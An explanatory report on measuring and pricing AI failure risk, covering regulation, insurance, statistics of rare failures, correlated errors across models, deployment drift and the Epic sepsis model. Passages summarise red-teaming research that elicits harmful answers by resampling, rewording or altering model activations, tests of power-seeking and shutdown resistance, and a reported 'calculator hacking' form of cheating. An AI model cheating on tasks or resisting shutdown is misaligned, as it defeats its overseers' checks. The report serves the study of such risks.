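The regulators left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's conventional credit-scoring model but not an AI agent that negotiates repayments with customers. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes it for leaving bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves. One argument for the exclusion is that a validation method designed for stable statistical models may not suit a vendor's model that changes every month. But the exclusion leaves banks without specific guidance on the systems they understand least. Examiners were still asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

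The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4 with a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by what could go wrong and how much freedom it has rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that a bank may keep a full inventory of its AI, adapt validation to models that change often, and monitor rare but harmful events as well as average performance.

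The word "may" matters because the framework creates no new requirements for banks. It also does not imply that a bank must add up its AI risk across systems. A bank could judge each of 300 systems acceptable without estimating how many serious failures to expect from all of them together.

### How insurers use tests and certificates

Most of insurers' exposure to failures by AI agents is "silent coverage", in which an existing policy neither explicitly covers AI nor excludes it, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). If the letter sorter loses a report of a gas leak, the vendor's general liability insurer might have to pay for an accident it never considered when it set the premium.

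Some insurers have responded with exclusions. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk that removes cover for injury and damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers also worry that one faulty model could cause losses for many customers at once. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding, for now, losses that result from failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. A vendor with such a policy would have no cover if its letter sorter failed because of a defect in the base model. Purchasers should therefore read the exclusions before relying on a vendor's insurance.

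Other insurers have begun to offer policies specifically for AI. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to decide whom to cover by asking about safeguards and staff training, and by requiring performance tests and attempts to make the system misbehave. Underwriters would use the scores as "quasi-actuarial data" in place of the records of past losses they normally use to set prices.

Insurers could also rely on certificates. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which arranges insurance for AI agents, created AIUC-1, a standard that covers areas such as security, safety and reliability. Companies that want a certificate need an outside audit and repeated technical tests. An underwriter can use the audit report to save time, or make certification a condition of cover. Insurers set a precedent in 1894 when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new dangers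 of electricity. Insurers have a reason to want strict tests because they pay for failures, whereas a vendor buying a certificate to impress customers may prefer easy ones. But AIUC also benefits if more companies seek certificates. Trout works at AIUC, although the report's other contributors include insurers, academics and employees of AI developers.

Insurers need more than test results to set a price. Suppose an audit has shown that the letter sorter misfiles at most about 20 urgent letters a year. If one misfiled letter in 20 leads to a claim, and claims average $40,000, the insurer should expect to pay up to $40,000 a year. If one in ten does, the figure doubles. The audit doesn't measure how many misfiled letters lead to claims or what each claim costs. Insurers normally learn those figures from years of claims.

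Insurers have few records of past losses from AI agents. Silent coverage makes the shortage worse, because insurers may pay for AI failures without recording that AI was the cause. Trout and colleagues want the industry to build a shared database of incidents, but they doubt that data on past losses will ever be enough to set prices. They estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so a price based on three years of claims would mostly reflect systems no longer in use.

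The available figures are poor substitutes for claims data. American Banker cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021, and a count of lawsuits doesn't show how many succeeded or what they cost per use. Trout and colleagues contrast two surveys: nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. "Adequate" is a lower standard than "mature", so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

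Insurers could test whether a certificate discount is justified by comparing claims at certified companies with claims at similar companies without certificates. Trout and colleagues suggest using test scores in place of loss data. This is reasonable when insurers have nothing better, but it is still mostly an assumption that better scores lead to fewer or smaller claims. A housing office shouldn't treat a vendor's low premium as independent proof that its product is safe, because the insurer may have based the premium on the same 92%.

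## Adding up failure risk across many systems

The city that bought the letter sorter also runs 200 other AI systems. Its finance director wants to know what all their failures will cost in a normal year and how bad the worst month could be. The director can't work out either from 200 acceptable test reports alone, because both estimates also require figures that no test contains.

### Expected loss

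Expected loss is the average loss over many periods like the one ahead. For one system it is the number of uses, times the failure rate, times the cost per failure. For a portfolio it is the sum over all the systems:

expected loss = Σ (uses × failure rate × cost per failure)

Banks have long estimated losses on loans in a similar way. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the banks' formula to AI agents, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the damage can reach. Both are Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, and their paper is preliminary.

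Here is the calculation for three of the city's systems, with invented figures.

| System | Uses a month | Failure rate | Cost per failure | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website chatbot | 100,000 | 2% | $0.50 | $1,000 |
| Meeting summariser | 1,000 | 10% | $8 | $800 |
| Housing-benefit checker | 500 | 1% | $3,000 | $15,000 |

The benefit checker has the highest success rate of the three systems but causes 89% of the loss. Their average success rate, about 96%, does not show this. If the city cut the summariser's failure rate from 10% to 1%, the average would rise by 3 points and the city would save $720 a month. Halving the benefit checker's failure rate would raise the average by less than 0.2 points but save $7,500 a month.

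An average benchmark score doesn't provide any of the three numbers in the formula. It doesn't measure how often the city uses a system. It gives a failure rate only for the test's own items, and an average across several benchmarks isn't the failure rate for any particular task. It also counts every error equally, no matter how serious it is.

Multiplying averages can give the wrong total cost of failures, even when the averages are right. In the housing office's test, the letter sorter misfiled 15 of 50 urgent letters and 25 of 450 others. Suppose a misfiled urgent letter costs $2,000 on average, because one in 20 leads to a $40,000 claim, and any other misfiled letter costs $5. The 40 errors then cost $30,125. The average cost of misfiling a letter picked at random is $204.50. If a manager multiplied that by 40, the result would be $8,180, little more than a quarter of the true figure.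 This estimate is too low because the sorter misfiles urgent letters more often than others, and those errors cost the most. The manager therefore needs to calculate the cost of each kind of failure separately and add the results.

### What a clean test rules out

The failure rate is the hardest of the three numbers to measure when failures are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a harmful output with a probability of one in a million. A system that answers a million queries a day will produce one such output a day on average, and about 63% of days will have at least one. A test of a few hundred items would almost certainly miss it.

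A clean test still sets a limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

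p ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the letter sorter's auditor reached a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, which follows from what statisticians call the rule of three. For the housing office, that meant up to about 20 mistakes a year. At a million uses a month, the same bound allows up to about 10,000 failures a month.

To show that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, an evaluator needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. If a person takes a minute to check each answer, that is 5,000 hours of work. A single failure in n tests raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator would then need about 474,000 tests in total to support the same claim.

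Each system's bound is the worst failure rate that fits the evidence, and the true rate may be far lower, so adding up 200 such bounds exaggerates the risk. Suppose each of the 200 systems passes 300 tests of its own with no failures. The chance of this is about e^(−300 × S), where S is the sum of the 200 failure rates. By the same reasoning as before, the city can be 95% confident that S is below 1%. In the worst case under this joint bound, the busiest system accounts for the entire 1%. If the systems average 10,000 uses a month and the busiest has 50,000, adding the separate bounds allows 20,000 failures a month, but the joint bound allows only 500. The city gets this tighter limit from the same tests, but loses it if the tests all overlook the same kind of failure, for example because nobody included handwritten documents.

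### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

An evaluator who can't run 300,000 tests may be able to extrapolate from a smaller number. A test normally records whether each answer was acceptable, but a query that gets an acceptable answer once may get a harmful one on the hundredth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each test query produces a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. They do this either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to give one particular harmful answer.

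The method next estimates how quickly the probabilities rise among the riskiest queries. It converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). According to extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given high score should fall roughly in a straight line as that score increases. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

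For example, suppose the riskiest one in 100 queries have at least a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest one in 1,000 have at least a one-in-1,000 chance. If p is the chance of a harmful answer, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in rarity, the riskiest query in 10,000 has about a one-in-180 chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 50. The evaluator would then expect harmful answers after release, even if the test produced none.

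Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, including some with only 100 queries, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Their method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown.

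A factor of ten is a wide margin for a budget, since a forecast of 100 failures would be compatible with 10 or 1,000. But a developer can still use such a forecast to judge whether to expect almost no failures or thousands, which is often impossible with the rule of three.

The forecasts depend on several assumptions:

- Queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who adapts to the model's refusals breaks this assumption, and so does a new group of users.
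- The ten riskiest test queries show the trend correctly. A different sample of queries could give a different line.
- The line stays straight. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, which is well short of the billions that a popular model receives.

Most of the main results also concern the probability of one specific harmful answer, although a model can word the same instructions in many ways. Forecasts were also accurate in a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key ingredient.

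Angell and colleagues address this last problem with a method that took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample answers from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as a thousandth of one. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a city that rents a model over the internet would have to ask the developer to run it.

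Their results also show that testing a single answer per query can miss much of the risk. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When they answered each request once, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 attempts per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. Rewording a request could also greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobia, that probability was less than one in a million for the model Phi-4, but the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 19%. An evaluator who tests one wording thoroughly may therefore learn little about the failure rate in use.

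### Screening 200 systems

Most of the city's systems will never get this much attention. Suppose 20 of the 200 systems are defective, and the city runs a quick test on all 200 to find them. The test catches 90% of defective systems and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defective** | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| **Sound** | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| **Total** | 27 | 173 | 200 |

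The test is useful because only about one in 86 of the systems that pass is defective, compared with one in ten of all the systems. But the city still runs two defective systems that passed, and staff may watch them less closely because of that. A manager who switched off all 27 flagged systems would also lose nine sound ones.

These proportions depend on how common defects are. If only two of the 200 systems were defective, the same test would flag about 12, of which 10 would be sound. Managers who keep finding nothing wrong with flagged systems may start to ignore the flags.

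A stricter test doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a defective system fails 1% of the time, a sound one fails 0.1% of the time, and every system gets 300 test items.

| Rule for passing | Defective systems passed, out of 20 | Sound systems flagged, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 1 | 47 |
| At most one failure | 4 | 7 |

The better rule is the one with the lower expected loss. If a defective system costs the city $100,000 a year and investigating a flagged one costs $2,000, the strict rule is better, because it prevents about $300,000 in losses for about $80,000 in extra investigations. If a defective system costs $5,000 a year, the lenient rule is better.

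The city could also give every system a second test. If the second test also caught 90% of defective systems, and its misses were independent of the first test's, it would find both of the systems the first test missed about 81% of the time. If both tests missed the same kinds of defects, the second would find neither. Shared mistakes are also a problem among the systems themselves.

### When systems fail together

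Failures are correlated when systems fail together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose each of the 200 systems has a 5% chance of a serious failure in any month. The city should expect 10 failures a month whether or not the systems are independent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Correlation therefore doesn't change the expected loss, as long as the loss from each failure stays the same. But it makes failures cluster, so the worst months have more of them.

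Let r be the correlation between the failures of two systems, with 0 for systems that fail independently and 1 for systems that always fail together. If all N systems have the same failure rate and every pair has the same r, the variance of their average is

(σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

where σ² is the variance of one system. For m independent systems the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent systems:

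m = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

If a city runs 200 AI systems and the correlation between any two systems' failures, r, is 0.1, its results will swing from month to month as much as if it ran about 10 independent systems. With 2,000 systems, the equivalent number would still be about 10, because it can never exceed 1/r.

The effective number measures the size of the swings but not their shape. The table shows three patterns that all average 10 failures a month.

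| Pattern | r | Most months | Bad months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent systems | 0 | Usually 4 to 16 failures | Very rarely above 20 |
| A shared fault about once a year | 0.1 | About 6 failures | About 56 failures |
| A rare collapse | 0.1 | About 9 failures | All 200 systems fail, about once in 16 years |

Although the last two patterns have the same failure rate, r and effective number, they call for different preparations. A city can keep enough staff to handle 56 failures, but for a total collapse it needs a way to work without AI for a while.

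Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs can't determine how often all the members of a group fail at once. Chen also tested 67 models on 330 competition maths questions. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the questions (5.2%), while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Because there were so few cases, the ratio of observed to predicted failures is uncertain, with a 90% range of 1.7 to 3.4. Some of the 17 questions may also have faulty answer keys, which would make every model look wrong. Even so, a manager who uses an average correlation to plan for the worst month may well plan for too few simultaneous failures.

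Correlation does raise expected loss when failures cost more if many happen at once. Suppose the city's staff can deal with 20 failures a month at $1,000 each, and every failure beyond that costs $5,000 because nobody gets to it in time. If the systems failed independently, 120 failures a year would cost about $120,000. With a shared fault once a year, the same number of failures would cost about $264,000.

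### Models that make the same mistakes

The best-known evidence that language models share mistakes comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers, they would have matched one third of the time. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the match rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

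The r in the formula measures whether models go wrong on the same questions. The 60% measures how often two models' wrong answers matched on questions they both got wrong, so it can't be used as r. Suppose two models each miss 100 of 1,000 questions. If only 10 of these are the same, the number expected by chance, r is zero, even if the models gave identical wrong answers to all 10. If they missed the same 100 questions but always chose different wrong answers, r would be 1 and their agreement would be zero.

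The agreement figure matters when one model checks another, since a checker that makes the same mistake will approve it. It also matters to the people models evaluate. In the same study, the researchers simulated up to 20 employers that each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked applicants independently at random. The total number of rejections was the same in both cases, but the language models rejected the same people more often.

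Other researchers have measured r. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to classify pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average r was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if the judges had been independent. A vote of all nine did no better than the best single judge. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) reports an average r of 0.285 for seven models, equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. A vote among the seven scored 88.6%, while the best single model scored 95.3%.

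### Whether changing provider helps

A city worried about shared failures might decide to buy from several providers. The evidence suggests that this helps less than people would expect.

Kim and colleagues' leaderboard study found that two models from the same company agreed in their mistakes more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Accurate models also tended to share mistakes with each other, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time, for example, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance.

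Studies from 2026 give the following values of r.

- Chen compared 15 models on questions from several subjects. The average r was 0.53 for two models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different providers. On a harder test the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.
- Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, compared copies of one model with a mixture of models. The average r was 0.68 between copies and 0.40 between different models, so ten agents were worth 1.4 independent ones in the first case and 2.2 in the second. These were mostly small models answering questions with two options.
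- Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and looked at the part of each model's behaviour that the gap between price and true value did not explain. More capable pairs behaved more alike. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference.

Replacing copies of one model with several different models seems to help a fair amount. Choosing those models from different providers adds much less. By Chen's figures, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to about 1.9 independent models if they all came from one provider, and 2.2 if they came from different providers.

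Ross and colleagues go further and argue that using more providers does not address the main cause of shared failures. Their evidence is too weak to support this claim, because seven models make only 21 pairs and a study that small could easily miss a moderate effect of provider. Using several providers also protects the city against problems that none of these experiments tested, such as one company's outage or a faulty update.

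Software engineers tried a similar remedy long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. In an experiment, Knight and Leveson found that the teams' programs often failed on the same inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with 12 language models and 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt, so a city that gives one model five differently worded prompts shouldn't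 count the results as independent.

### Shared weaknesses or hard questions

Models may also fail together just because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzes the data from both leaderboards, accounting for the difficulty of each question as well as the accuracy of each model. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

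They are careful not to conclude that the models are independent. Their method estimates a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the method will treat the questions in it as hard and find no remaining correlation between the models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost uncorrelated, and the correlation appeared only after they added models from other companies.

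Kohli measured difficulty differently, by how much the 100 people disagreed about each item. Difficulty measured this way explained only about 7% of the gap between the judges' actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5% with finer categories. Language models apparently also get the same questions wrong when people don't find those questions hard.

The cause makes no difference to the city's budget, because failures that coincide strain its staff either way, but it does matter for choosing a remedy. If difficult letters cause the failures, a new provider's model will probably fail on them too, and the office would do better to send those letters to a person. If a quirk of one model causes the failures, a different model may help.

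### From laboratory results to a portfolio

The city can't use any of these figures directly in the formula for its 200 systems. In nearly all of the experiments, different models did the same task, whereas the city's portfolio is closer to one base model doing many tasks. The letter sorter and the benefit checker never receive the same question, so an r measured question by question doesn't apply to them. The city needs the correlation between its systems' failures in the same month, which the experiments didn't measure.

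In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), who work in insurance, adapted several base models to four text tasks. A base model that made more errors on one task usually made more on the others, particularly when the tasks were similar, such as judging the mood of financial news and of financial tweets. Sorting news by topic followed the pattern less closely. The experiments were small, and they show that a weak base model tends to be weak at several tasks, not that several systems fail at the same time. Still, they suggest that a city shouldn't treat tests of five systems built on one base model as five unrelated pieces of evidence.

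Ross and colleagues also built an artificial market in which AI agents traded a single asset. The agents kept the price closer to the asset's true value than random traders did, until the researchers fed them all the same false commentary. The average error then rose to between five and seven times that of a market with only random traders. This illustrates how agreement among agents can become dangerous when they share information, but the simulation is limited evidence because real markets have many assets and traders who adapt. The researchers leave open whether the same thing would happen outside finance.

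Nagaraj and Lee reach the most pessimistic conclusion, that a shared base model creates a risk that neither a larger portfolio nor monitoring can remove. Their argument is mathematical, with numbers that are only illustrative, and it applies to harm that nobody can intercept or reverse. A large payment to a fraudster fits that description better than a misfiled letter, which staff can move to the right queue once they notice it.

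The city could estimate its own r from its incident records. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applies this method to five models. The variance of their combined answers was about three times what it would have been for independent models, so the five were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. If the city's 200 systems failed independently and averaged 10 failures a month, the monthly count would have a variance of 9.5. If the actual variance over the past few years was 95, or ten times as large, the 200 systems are equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and r is about 0.045.

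A few years of monthly totals give only a rough estimate of r, and busy seasons can look like correlation. The records also can't include a collapse that hasn't happened yet. To account for one, the finance director can set r aside and estimate what a week without each base model would cost. If 120 of the 200 systems use the same model, the director needs only a list of those systems, how often people use them and what each failure costs.

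## How deployed systems come to differ from the ones tested

The finance director's estimates all rest on failure rates measured on a particular day. The housing office's 92% is for version 4.2 of the letter sorter, with one set of instructions, on letters that tenants sent last year. Even if that figure is exactly right, it may not apply to the product the office runs today.

### How a correct result can mislead

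The vendor may switch to a newer base model that sorts most letters better but urgent ones worse. It may also keep the model and change the configuration. If it saves money by having the model read only the first page of each letter, the product will miss a gas leak that a tenant mentions on the second.

The mix of letters can change even if the software doesn't. In the office's test, a tenth of the letters were urgent, and the product correctly filed 70% of those and about 94% of the rest. If a cold winter raises the urgent share to 30%, overall accuracy falls to about 87%. The office can calculate this because it has a separate figure for each group, but it has no figure for letters in a language that the test left out.

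Personalisation makes a system behave differently for different users. A chatbot that remembers a user's earlier conversations may answer that user differently from an evaluator, who usually tests it with its memory empty.

Staff may also use a system for something nobody tested. Suppose they start ranking tenants for emergency housing by how many urgent letters the sorter has logged for each. The 92% provides no evidence that this ranking is fair or accurate.

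### One base model in three systems

Brundage and colleagues name several kinds of abstraction error besides the strong product with poorly guarded weights. They write about AI developers, but companies that only use AI can make the same errors. Suppose an insurer builds three systems on one base model: a chat service that answers customers' questions, a claims tool that reads documents and recommends payments, and an agent that sends money to customers' bank accounts.

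Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. The insurer might well offer its chat service for audit because customers use it every day and the company has worked hardest on it. The auditor may correctly conclude that the service rarely gives wrong advice, but a board member who hears that "our AI passed its audit" may not realise that nobody examined the agent with payment rights.

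Configuration drift is a change in a system's settings that makes audit results out of date. Suppose that when the auditor tested the claims tool, a person had to approve every payment above $500. After a storm causes a backlog, a manager raises the limit to $5,000. The tool makes as many mistakes as before, but nobody now catches those on claims between $500 and $5,000. Audit results can also be inaccurate from the start if the auditor tests a trial copy whose settings never matched those of the live system.

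Safe components can also form an unsafe combination. The chat service can't pay anyone, the claims tool only makes recommendations, and the agent pays only what the claims tool recommends, so each might pass its own test. The insurer then connects them to speed up small claims. A customer falsely tells the chat service that a garage has confirmed a $400 repair, and the service accurately includes this in its summary. The claims tool, which was tested only with verified documents, treats the summary as verified too and recommends payment, and the agent pays. To find this problem, someone would have had to test the whole chain with a dishonest customer.

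A combined system can also be safer than its parts. Brundage and colleagues point out that strong controls can keep the risk low even when the model has worrying tendencies. An auditor therefore can't work out the risk of the insurer's system just by adding up the results for its components.

### The Epic sepsis model

A model used in hospitals to predict sepsis did much worse in an outside test than its developer had reported. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes.

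In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The main measure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

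At the alert threshold studied, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. In all but 183 of the 843 cases it caught, the patient received antibiotics in time anyway.

*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from IHPI, a health policy institute at the university, attributes much of the gap to how each side defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. A model could score well on that test by flagging patients whom doctors were already treating. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the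 one that matters to patients.

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) cites the same case as an example of developers testing a model on one population and hospitals using it on another. Singh's account suggests that this mismatch was at most part of the problem in Michigan, and that construct validity was a larger part. A later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals provides better evidence of a population effect. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other conditions in very sick patients.

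In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, without showing the scores to clinicians.

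| Version | Test | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic's own | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | Michigan, 2021 | 0.63 |
| 2 | Epic's own, at three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| 2 | Four health systems, after tuning | 0.82–0.92 |
| 2 | Boston area, using each patient's highest score | 0.86 |
| 2 | Boston area, judging predictions hour by hour | 0.62 |
| 2 | Boston area, hour by hour, with repeat alerts muted | 0.53 |

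Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model beat version 1 on every measure at all four health systems, and this time the results supported Epic's figures. But the health systems needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At a threshold of 37, the first would have caught fewer cases. Even with thresholds chosen for each health system, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model's true accuracy may be somewhat lower, because alerts may have prompted clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

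The Boston results show how much the alert settings matter. Many hospitals temporarily mute repeat alerts so that staff don't get too many. Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by muting alerts for eight hours after each one, and the model then did little better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms had silenced the alerts that would have come shortly before sepsis began. Tuning might have improved the model, but the 0.86 and 0.53 scores come from the same untuned model and the same patients.

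Neither study of version 2 measured whether it helped patients. Ho and colleagues point out that an accurate clinical tool may fail to improve health if it fits badly into hospital routines or if doctors don't follow its advice.

More hospitals now test such models themselves. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports on a federal survey in which 71% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier. Only 58% evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after launch. About half of the hospitals contacted responded, and the survey doesn't show how thorough the checks were.

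Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that hospitals with any AI use it for an average of about nine of 16 listed purposes, so a hospital that checks "most" of its models can still leave several unchecked. Old versions also stay in use. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 health care organisations were using version 2 and that more than 100 still used the original, to which the good results for version 2 don't apply.

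### Personalised answers

In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) compared ordinary tests with the answers people get in their own accounts. They asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 questions into their chatbots and send back the answers. They also put the questions repeatedly to the same two models with no account or history.

When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time in the ordinary test but only 35% of the time in users' accounts. Some variety in recommendations is welcome, since different people may want different ones. But answers to two medical questions also varied more in users' accounts, although each had only one right answer. These two questions aren't typical, because the researchers had chosen questions that the models already answered inconsistently.

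The researchers tested how much personalisation could change a whole benchmark score by running 514 questions for ten simulated users, giving the models either a user profile or someone's past conversations. Scores varied by about 3.7 points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a leaderboard. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower for every simulated user than in any ordinary run.

These were small models, and newer ones may be more consistent. The comparison with real accounts may also overstate the effect of personalisation, because chatbot companies add their own instructions, which were absent from the ordinary test. Still, anyone buying an assistant with a memory should test it with the memory filled. This matters much less for the letter sorter if it handles each letter without any memory of earlier ones.

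*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four models could replace real users in judging the output of a personalised research tool. None predicted whether users would be satisfied more accurately than always guessing the more common answer would.

### Tests that predict behaviour in use

Some tests predict live behaviour fairly well. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI tried on its GPT-5 series. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. A new model then wrote the next reply, and another model graded it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers graded the new model's real conversations in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those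 from the test.

When the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was correct 54% of the time. Most of the simulation's predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but it was high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

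For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, since many rates had barely changed. The simulation was more useful for larger changes, where it beat that assumption in 8 of 11 categories. Its worst error was for a form of cheating that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

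The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and live environments, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the old conversations were a fairly good stand-in for the new ones. But the study left out business accounts and access through OpenAI's API, so the city can't assume the same rates apply to products built on these models.

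Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, tried to predict whether changes to an AI assistant would make people use it more. They compared their predictions with live experiments, in which the company showed the old and new versions to randomly chosen groups of users. After settling on a method, they applied it to 113 comparisons from eight new experiments. A raw test score predicted the results poorly, with an F1 of 34%, and gave the wrong direction 31 times. When the team used earlier experiments to convert the same score into a predicted change in use, the F1 rose to 81% and the direction was never wrong.

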